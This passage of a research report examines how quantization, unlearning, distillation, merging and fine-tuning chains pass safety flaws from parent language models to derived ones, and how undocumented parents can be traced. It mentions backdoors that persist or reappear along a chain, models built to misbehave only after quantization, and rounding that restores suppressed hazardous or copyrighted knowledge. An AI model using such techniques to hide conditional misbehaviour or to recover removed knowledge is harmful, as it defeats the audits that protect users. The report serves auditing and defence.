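| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the rise of 6.2 points and the fall of 10.3 points were statistically significant. By human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rise was larger, at 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its fall was not a clear gain in safety.

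Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, moved the results in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour. At half their real size, the errors still lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points. The exact pattern of rounding errors therefore determined the direction of each change. Quantizing to Q4_K_M changed neither model's behaviour, although another format with the same number of bits per weight did change Qwen2.5-3B's. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

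These results suggest that audits disagree because they test different combinations of model and quantizer, and a result for one combination may not hold for another. AWQ, for example, reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B.

A model's size and age may affect how well it tolerates very low precision. In Kadadekar's models, llama.cpp's 2-bit format changed judged refusal rates by up to 16 points, but Ferrara's model showed no loss at 2.8 bits. Kadadekar's models date from 2023 and 2024 and Ferrara's from 2026, so Ferrara's could have held up better because of its size or because stronger safety training gave its refusals wider margins. Neither study varied size and age separately. In other tests, Dutta and colleagues found fewer flips in larger models, but Hua and colleagues found that larger models' bias scores were not consistently more stable.

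The choice of language model used to label the answers does not explain the drop in refusals. A second model relabelled 11,470 of the answers in Kadadekar's study and agreed with the first on 90 percent of them, and none of the main conclusions changed.

### Were the stereotypes already there?

The choice of judge affects the results far more for Ferrara's open-ended questions. One judge was a small model from the same Qwen family as the model under test, and the other was Claude Sonnet 5, from a different company. The table gives the share of answers in which each judge found a stereotype.

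| Bits per weight | Qwen judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 2.8 | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.1 | 7.8% | 26.6% |

With the Qwen judge, the bias rate nearly doubled as precision fell. With the independent judge, the rate was much higher and hardly changed, which suggests that most of the bias came from the parent and that quantization added little. These figures mainly show that refusal and multiple-choice tests had missed a bias already present at about 5 bits, although Ferrara describes increased bias as the main side effect of quantization.

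The open-ended test was never run on the full-precision model, so its rate is unknown. A check on five other model families provides indirect evidence. In that check, the independent judge found stereotypes in 20 to 30 percent of answers at both 8 and 2 bits, with no clear difference between the two. Since 8-bit copies usually behave much like their originals, the full-precision models probably had similar rates. But the check used only 60 answers per copy, so it could have missed a moderate increase.

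In a second test, however, quantization appeared to increase bias. Ferrara asked the 27-billion-weight model to continue biased texts, and the independent judge's bias rate rose from 13.5 percent at 5.2 bits to 23.0 percent at 2.8 bits. The Qwen judge's rate rose from 3.5 to 21.9 percent. Quantization may therefore add bias when a prompt already leans towards a stereotype, even if it adds little on ordinary open-ended questions.

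## What happens to knowledge the parent was trained to suppress?

Developers use unlearning to make a finished model lose something it has learned, such as the text of a copyrighted novel or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They do this because retraining a large model without the unwanted material is usually too expensive. If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, the knowledge may reappear in a derived model.

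Most unlearning methods minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The first part lowers the probability of the unwanted text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, puts no limit on this reduction, so used alone it can destroy the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes weaker updates once the text has become much less probable than it was in the original model. The second part preserves the model's other behaviour, either by ordinary training on text worth keeping or by penalizing KL divergence from the original model's predictions for that text. The weight λ balances the two parts.

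### How rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning changes a model's weights only slightly, to protect its other abilities, so rounding can erase the changes. In the previous section, a 4-bit step of 0.1 turned both 0.52 and 0.54 into 0.5. At 8 bits, they become 0.51875 and 0.5375, so nearly all of the change survives. If 4-bit rounding cancels the change in almost every weight, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

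Some small changes survive rounding because the weight lies near a boundary between two rounded values. A move from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses the boundary at 0.55, so the 4-bit weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times the original change. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.02 has a one-in-five chance of crossing one.

Real changes can be far smaller than that. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared the language model Llama-2-7B before and after it unlearned a set of news articles. About 83 percent of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003. With a 4-bit step of 0.268, a change of that size would cross a boundary about one time in 9,000. More than 99.9 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as before.

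That share is probably lower in practice, because Mishra and Mehreen used one rounding step for the whole model or for each weight matrix, while common 4-bit formats use finer steps for small groups of weights. About 99 percent of the weights also rounded to the same value at 8 bits, yet 8-bit copies often keep the effects of unlearning, so a high share of identical weights is not enough to show that the knowledge has returned.

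### What came back after 4-bit rounding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the problem in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They made models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels while trying to preserve related knowledge, such as the contents of a Harry Potter fan wiki. They measured how closely the models' continuations matched the original text and how well the models answered questions about it. With unlearning methods that protected other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding.

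The table shows their results for the novels, using gradient ascent with the KL penalty. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Match with the novels, full precision | Match with the novels, 4 bits | Fan-wiki answers, full precision | Fan-wiki answers, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| Control trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |

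The control never trained on the novels, and rounding did not raise its score, so the text that returned must have come from the parent. The control's score of about 14 is the overlap to expect without that training.

Unlearning had also lowered the model's fan-wiki score, but rounding raised it to almost exactly that of the original model after rounding. Random damage to the weights would be unlikely to improve a model's answers, so the recovery suggests that rounding had largely cancelled the unlearning, including its side effects.

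Rounding to 8 bits changed little. The more careful 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, did no better than plain rounding on the news articles. Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods calibrate on general text, so they don't specifically preserve the small changes that suppress particular articles.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same news results as a rise from about 13 to 54 percent. These figures differ from the earlier ones largely because of the baseline. They match the text scores divided by the original model's full-precision score of 58.4. Dividing by the rounded original's score of 34.2 instead would make the second figure 92 percent. The 54 percent figure shows how much of the original ability a user of the 4-bit model gets, and the 92 percent figure shows how far rounding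 has undone the unlearning.

Wang and colleagues also propose a different explanation. They plotted the loss around an unlearned model's weights and found that forgetting held only in a narrow region, while retained knowledge was less sensitive to changes in the weights. They suggest that rounding pushes the model out of that region. This could explain why forgetting is fragile, but not, by itself, why damaged fan-wiki knowledge improved. Both mechanisms may contribute.

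The knowledge does not always return. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues ran the same six unlearning methods on the same two collections in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). Under full fine-tuning, no score for unwanted knowledge rose by more than 1.4 points after 4-bit rounding, and most stayed the same or fell. On the news articles, some methods had barely worked at full precision, which left little to return. But on the novels, gradient ascent with either form of protection had reduced the text match to zero, and it stayed at zero after rounding. The outcome therefore depends on how the developer carries out the unlearning as well as on the number of bits.

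### Methods meant to survive rounding

Larger changes could help, but they damage a model's other abilities when made throughout the network. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the network where the forgetting loss has the largest gradients. In the fiction experiment above, it lowered the 4-bit text match from 75.6 to 16.4, and the fan-wiki score also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Combined with another unlearning method, SURE reduced a separate score for factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero.

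Wang and colleagues instead prepare the model for rounding during training. For each weight, they compute

ρ = F_forget / F_retain

where each F is the average squared gradient of the corresponding loss, a rough measure of how sharply that loss curves. A high ρ marks a weight whose rounding would disturb forgetting much more than it would disturb retained knowledge. The method rounds the rows containing the highest-scoring weights whenever it computes the forgetting loss, so the model has to forget with those weights already rounded. It also restricts training to the layers with the most influence on forgetting relative to retention.

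The table gives results at 4 bits for the news articles, again with gradient ascent and the KL penalty.

| Model at 4 bits | Match with unwanted articles | Answers about unwanted articles | Answers about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard unlearning | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Control trained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

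Both methods brought the unwanted knowledge close to the control's level. The newer one preserved more of the other knowledge, though still less than the control had. It also helped with AWQ and GPTQ, reducing the text match from about 33 to 26 and 24, respectively.

Abitante and colleagues used LoRA to concentrate the changes. LoRA can be trained at learning rates of 0.0001 or more, at least ten times those common in unlearning, so its changes are more likely to cross rounding boundaries. They merged the LoRA addition into the parent's weights before rounding, so rounding could still erase it like any other change. On the novels, gradient ascent with the KL penalty then left both measures of unwanted knowledge at or near zero, both at full precision and at 4 bits.

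The ordinary fine-tuned models had shown so little recovery that LoRA's main advantages were in other areas. With NPO and continued training on the fan wiki, for example, LoRA raised the 4-bit fan-wiki score from 50.2 to 58.1. It also made some results worse. With the same method on the news articles, it raised the text match at full precision from 26.9 to 46.4.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents MASC, a method that lowers the score of each unwanted token only until it no longer clearly exceeds the scores of the model's likeliest alternatives. Training stops when this holds for enough tokens. If at least 40 tokens in a 50-token passage each have a probability of 0.5 or less, the chance of reproducing the whole passage is at most 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. This limit applies only to the exact wording, so the model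 could still give the same facts in other words.

MASC was compared with several older methods, including SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) and RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted material in a random direction. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the unwanted text.

| Model | Novels, full precision | Novels, 4 bits | News, full precision | News, 4 bits |
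|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.7 | 94.0 | 57.3 | 46.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 | 6.3 | 39.4 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Control trained without the texts | 14.5 | 14.0 | 20.3 | 20.1 |

At full precision, SimNPO appeared to have removed the novels completely, while RMU left a text match of 11.1. After rounding to 4 bits, SimNPO's score was more than eight times RMU's, so a developer who had chosen SimNPO for its full-precision results would have picked the method that failed after rounding.

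MASC's results were more stable, although its score for answering questions about the unwanted news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the control's 35.4. Di Gennaro and colleagues train only a LoRA addition, which may explain some of MASC's resistance to rounding.

A method that does better at full precision may lose its advantage after rounding. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, also update only the layers that most affect forgetting relative to retention. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, on TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning made-up information. Before unlearning, the text match was 58 when converted to a 100-point scale.

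| Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranjan and colleagues' method | 12.4 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| SURE with NPO | 16.0 | 20.6 | 24.2 |

The new method had a clear lead at full precision but none at 4 bits, although it still preserved slightly more of the other knowledge. Most of the increase had already occurred at 8 bits, so 8-bit rounding is not always safe for an unlearned model.

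Mishra and Mehreen's remedy did little to reduce the text match. It adds a penalty unless each of the model's logits for unwanted text differs from the original model's by at least 0.5. They reasoned that changing the logits enough would require weight changes large enough to survive rounding. But a logit depends on many weights, so tiny changes can add up. If 4,096 weights each change by 0.0003 and all their inputs are 1, the logit changes by about 1.2, yet 4-bit rounding could erase all of those weight changes. In their test on news articles, the 4-bit model's text match was 24.4 without the penalty. With the penalty, the best of ten settings scored 24.2, and the worst scored 37.0, which was about the same as the model before unlearning.

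### Two students with the same outputs

Fine-tuning can also restore suppressed knowledge, sometimes after only a few training steps. One possible reason is that unlearning methods do not make the model behave enough like one without the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a near-perfect match would stop the knowledge from returning.

In one experiment, a language model with 100 million weights learned from equal amounts of English and Korean text. A second model with the same structure learned from English alone, to show how a model with no knowledge of Korean behaves. Two student models then learned to match the English-only model's token probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end of training, both students' outputs were almost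 identical to the English-only model's.

Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean text. The student that had started from the bilingual weights learned Korean quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned much more slowly, at about the same speed as the English-only teacher. The result held at every learning rate they tried, and in a second experiment where the models kept addition and subtraction but had to lose multiplication and division.

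The comparison separates inheritance through starting weights from inheritance through a teacher's outputs. Both students had the same structure, teacher and goal, and their outputs were almost identical before the Korean training. They differed in their starting weights, so the faster student's advantage must have come from the bilingual parent's weights. The teacher had never learned Korean, so it could not have passed any on through its outputs.

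Two networks can give identical outputs even if only one retains a suppressed skill. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, s and k, where k represents the skill and s controls whether it reaches the output. In one network, k = 5 and unlearning has set s to 0. In another, which never learned the skill, k = 0.1 and s = 0. Both output 0 for every input.

Suppose we now train each network for one step to output 1 when the input is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient is −k with respect to s and 0 with respect to k.

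| Network | s after one step | k after one step | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill suppressed | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Skill never learned | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The first network moves a quarter of the way to the right answer in one step, while the second barely moves. Real language models are far more complicated, but the example shows why testing outputs alone cannot distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge.

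The number-list experiments showed that a model's outputs can pass hidden traits to another model with the same starting weights. A randomly initialised student doesn't share its teacher's starting weights, so a teacher trained to suppress some knowledge should be much less likely to pass that knowledge on.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers seldom have a teacher that was never trained on the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers that had been trained on everything and had then unlearned part of it. They used three unlearning methods and distilled each teacher into a student that started from random weights. These students relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained only on filtered data.

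The quality of the unlearning still mattered, since distillation can leave behind knowledge that is absent from the teacher's outputs but can pass on whatever still appears in them. The least successful case was RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher correctly answered 62 percent of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems. A teacher from another method scored 80 percent and 1.3 percent on the same two groups of problems, and it produced a more resistant student.

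Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model, then uses distillation to repair it. The copy starts from the weights

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where θ_unlearned stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the student is an exact copy. With α = 1 and β = 1, it starts from random weights.

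For example, if an unlearned weight is 0.54, the noise value is 0.3, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student's weight starts at 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.234. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the student has recovered at least 95 percent of its performance on the wanted material or has been trained once on all the pretraining data.

A larger α made the students slower to relearn the unwanted skill but required more training to repair them. The strength of the noise mattered less. At UNDO's strongest setting, the students were about as resistant to relearning as models retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

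These figures come from small models and clearly separated skills. Lee and colleagues also used UNDO to remove knowledge of biology and cybersecurity that could help people cause harm from Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 percent of its original pretraining data. It remains uncertain whether UNDO keeps its advantage in large models, and with what drawbacks.

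UNDO also takes much more compute than ordinary unlearning. Developers who already plan to distil a model need little extra compute to unlearn first. But if the student starts from a pretrained base model, as DeepSeek's did, that model may already have learned the unwanted material, and unlearning in the teacher would not remove it.

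## How can a flaw be traced through a chain of derived models?

A derived model often becomes the parent of another. One developer may distil a model, and others may then fine-tune the student, merge it with another model and quantize the result. A flaw in the final version that someone downloads may have originated several steps earlier.

### What real chains look like

Three developers in turn trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, which often gave stereotyped answers in the audit of reasoning models. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepSeek trained it on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and a third team trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning.

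Other chains include a merge, which combines the weights of several models with the same structure, usually as a weighted average. Monarch-7B, one of the test cases for *modelDNA*, is a merge of three models that all descend from Mistral-7B, and AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. Some groups convert popular models into smaller or more convenient formats. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these groups accounted for over 22 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025.

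Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 recorded fine-tuning links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The links formed 40,922 overlapping chains of three models and 10,965 of four, and some families were nearly 40 generations deep. The Granite 3.1 family, which began with one IBM model, had 147 members in five generations.

Some families are far larger. In a 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models. Laufer and colleagues found that quantized models rarely have descendants, but Unsloth's rank suggests that developers can build on repackaged versions too.

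Records of these chains are poor. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, fewer than 30 percent of models on Hugging Face had their parent listed in 2025. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation also shrinks along the chain, with a parent's description about twice as long as its child's on average. Even when the parent is known, the method of reuse may not be recorded. Ajibode and colleagues could trace the methods in 31,795 chains from existing labels, and in 131,788 after inferring missing labels.

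### Why a chain is slow to undo

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that build on Chinese models with downloadable weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warned that developers can adapt and rename such a model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They compared such models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. They argued that an AI model is harder to trace than equipment, and that replacing its derivatives can take months.

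DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models, including one behind an AI assistant. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so spending records would not show how much they depend on these models.

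These figures concern the cost of replacing a model and are not evidence that it has passed on a flaw, but they show why a company would want to know its models' ancestry before it finds one. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the committees recommended an "AI bill of materials", or list of components. A complete list would need to include teachers as well as base models. The committees cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had secretly collected outputs from American models to replicate their abilities, so some of these chains may include an American teacher that is not named in any public record.

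### What happens over several steps

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face and reconstructed the links between them. About 96 percent of the resulting chains had only two models. To test robustness, they attacked both models in ten parent-child pairs with six methods that changed characters, words or whole sentences. Each pair covers a single round of fine-tuning, so the study does not show whether weakness accumulates over a longer chain.

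In eight pairs, all based on the BERT architecture, the child was easier to attack than its parent, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. In the other two, based on an architecture called Electra, the child was more robust. The study gives an average increase of 12.6 points, which, if it covers all ten pairs, implies a fall of about 4 points for Electra. Between 71 and 79 percent of the attacks that worked on a parent also worked on its child. (The paper gives one figure in its introduction and the other in its results.)

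The increases varied widely. The two largest, of more than 30 and 35 points, were in pairs where the child had a different task from its parent. One child detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and the other sorts financial text by environmental and social topics. All the attacks started from English film and product reviews, so these models may have failed partly because the reviews were so unlike the text they were made for. The study also had no control models, and two Electra pairs are too few to show that the architecture caused the difference.

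The backdoors described earlier did not fade by a constant share at each step, so the result of one step may not predict the result of several. If 79 percent of successful attacks still work after one step, for example, it does not follow that about half will work after three. In Zhan and colleagues' models, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the effect and reinforcement learning barely changed the rest. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the success rate hardly moved through three stages. The part of a backdoor that survives one round of training may also be unaffected by further training of a similar kind.

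A flaw can also disappear at one step and return at a later one. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was hard to detect until supervised fine-tuning taught the models the chat format, and 4-bit rounding restored text from the Harry Potter novels that unlearning had suppressed. Finding no flaw in a model midway through a chain therefore does not show that the models derived from it are free of the flaw.

Merging can have a similar effect. The fine-tuned animal sorter described earlier has weights of −1 for shape and 3 for the yellow square, so it gives a badger with a square a score of 2 and labels it a fox. Suppose someone merges it with a clean model whose weights are −1 and 0.

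| Share of the flawed model in the merge | Merged weights | Score for a badger with a square | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (−1, 3) | 2 | Fox |
| 50% | (−1, 1.5) | 0.5 | Fox |
| 30% | (−1, 0.9) | −0.1 | Badger |

At 30 percent the fault no longer shows, but the output is still most of the way to a wrong answer, and a small change in later fine-tuning could bring the fault back. Deep networks are less predictable than this linear example. In Qin and colleagues' pairs, every child was made from its parent by fine-tuning, not by merging, distillation or quantization. Nobody appears to have followed a single flaw through distillation, fine-tuning, merging and quantization in turn, with a control at each step.

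### Finding a parent that nobody recorded

When the weights are available, the most direct method is to compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that they still point in almost the same direction as the parent's, whereas independently trained models have unrelated weights. *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model with 7 billion weights and compares this sample with samples from known base models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

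In a test on 13 models with well-documented origins, the tool ranked the right parent first every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, but the lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, well above the highest for a wrong one, 0.66.

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a comparison with unrelated models. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. People then compared the score with the correlations between unrelated models, which were about 0.3 to 0.7.

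The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. If a weight is 0.50 in one parent, 0.60 in the other and 0.53 in the merged model, the second parent's share is 0.03/0.10, or 30 percent. One weight proves nothing, but a real merge should give roughly the same share across hundreds of thousands of them. *modelDNA* finds the shares α₁, α₂ and so on that best fit

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

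where y is the merged model's sampled weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are those of the candidate parents. For Monarch-7B, it estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method only considers the candidates it is given. When the developers left AlphaMonarch-7B's true parent off the list, the calculation assigned a share of 0.44 to one of its grandparents.

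Comparing weights can identify a distilled student's base model but not its teacher. *modelDNA* also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48. It could not assess a GPTQ copy because it cannot unpack that format. Deliberately rearranging the weights defeats three of its four types of comparison.

Comparing responses can work for distilled models too. Luan and colleagues give both models the ordinary inputs that the suspected parent classifies with the least confidence, then measure how far apart the outputs are. They use independently trained reference models to establish how large that distance normally is. They tested the method on 250 classifiers covering seven kinds of reuse, including fine-tuning, distillation, pruning and quantization. It achieved an F1 score of 0.984 using only the output probabilities and 1.0 with access to the models'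 internals. (F1 combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found, and 1 is perfect.)

Those models were classifiers. Language models add a difficulty, because two students of the same teacher may write alike even when neither is the other's parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares responses from models in the Llama and Qwen families, including merged models, using five answers to each of 300 prompts. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for a set of ancestors instead of a single parent. One type of test hides a model's parent and grandparent among eight unrelated models. The correct answers come from the parents that developers declared on Hugging Face, so the test can only include chains that developers recorded.

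Semantic fingerprinting, Ajibode and colleagues' method, examines the names of the settings in a model's configuration file and the model's tags on Hugging Face, without using its weights or responses. Quantized models often have extra settings for the rounding, and models adapted to a particular task may lose general settings for text generation. A classifier trained on such patterns predicted the model type with 97.7 percent accuracy and the kind of task with 91.3 percent. The method can suggest that someone quantized or merged a model, but it does not identify an unknown parent or detect a flaw.

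| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Weights of the model and candidate parents | Teachers in distillation; changed layer counts; some quantized formats; rearranged weights |
| Comparing responses | Outputs of both models, suitable inputs and independent reference models | The difference between a parent and a close relative |
| Semantic fingerprinting | Configuration file and tags | The identity of an unrecorded parent |

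If the developer wrote a description of the model, a language model can also search it for the parent's name. Yang and colleagues found that this method identified the base model with 87 percent accuracy for programming models in 2023.

### A worked audit

Suppose the conservation group downloads a 4-bit wildlife classifier that someone else fine-tuned, and it labels 30 percent of badgers in snow as foxes. The uploader has not named the parent model. The group compares the classifier's weights and responses with those of several public wildlife classifiers and finds a clear match. This parent already recognises foxes and badgers, so the group can test every model in the chain on the same 1,000 pictures of badgers in snow.

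Next, the group asks the uploader for the full-precision version and the fine-tuning pictures. It uses those pictures to fine-tune a different public classifier as a control, then quantizes the control the same way as the suspect model. It should also check that this classifier is not a renamed relative of the suspect parent.

The table shows five possible sets of results, as the percentage of badgers labelled as foxes.

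| Likely main source | Parent | Fine-tuned, full precision | Fine-tuned, 4 bits | Control, full precision | Control, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 35 | 28 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| New data | 35 | 28 | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| Parent's flaw, restored by rounding | 35 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Damage from rounding | 6 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 29 |
| Unclear | 6 | 28 | 30 | 7 | 8 |

In the first row, the control's 10 percent error is the amount to expect from the new pictures and the difficulty of the task. The parent adds an estimated 18 percentage points, and rounding adds 2. The group could switch to another parent or fine-tune on more pictures of badgers in snow.

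The second row has the same figures for the parent and both versions of the derived model, but the control is almost as bad. The new data is therefore enough to produce the flaw, and switching parents would hardly help. The group should repeat the test with controls from several different parents, in case the first control's parent happened to have the same flaw.

In the third and fourth rows, the full-precision model passes the test and the 4-bit copy fails. If the 4-bit control does well, rounding has probably undone the correction that fine-tuning made to the parent's flaw. If the control also does badly, this kind of rounding probably damages the ability to recognise badgers in snow, whichever parent the model came from.

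The last row is the hardest to explain because the fine-tuned model has a flaw that neither the parent nor the control has. The group can fine-tune the parent again on the pictures the uploader supplied. If the flaw returns, it comes from combining that parent with that data, as with a backdoor that appears only after further training. If it doesn't, the uploader may have used other data or an intermediate model that is missing from the records.

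A small rise in errors may be due to chance. In the first row, rounding raises the error rate by 2 points, which means 20 more errors in 1,000 pictures. If 40 answers became wrong and 20 became right, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. If 120 became wrong and 100 became right, it would arise about 20 percent of the time. The group should therefore count how many answers changed in each direction as well as compare the totals.

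If the parent is the likely source, the group can repeat the audit one step up the chain. For a merged parent, it would test each of the merged models and repeat the merge without the suspect one. For a distilled parent, it would test the base model and the teacher, and train a control student on the same pictures with answers from a different teacher. The group can use the weights to identify the base model, but to find an unnamed teacher it must compare the parent's responses with those of every plausible candidate, including any available only as an online service.
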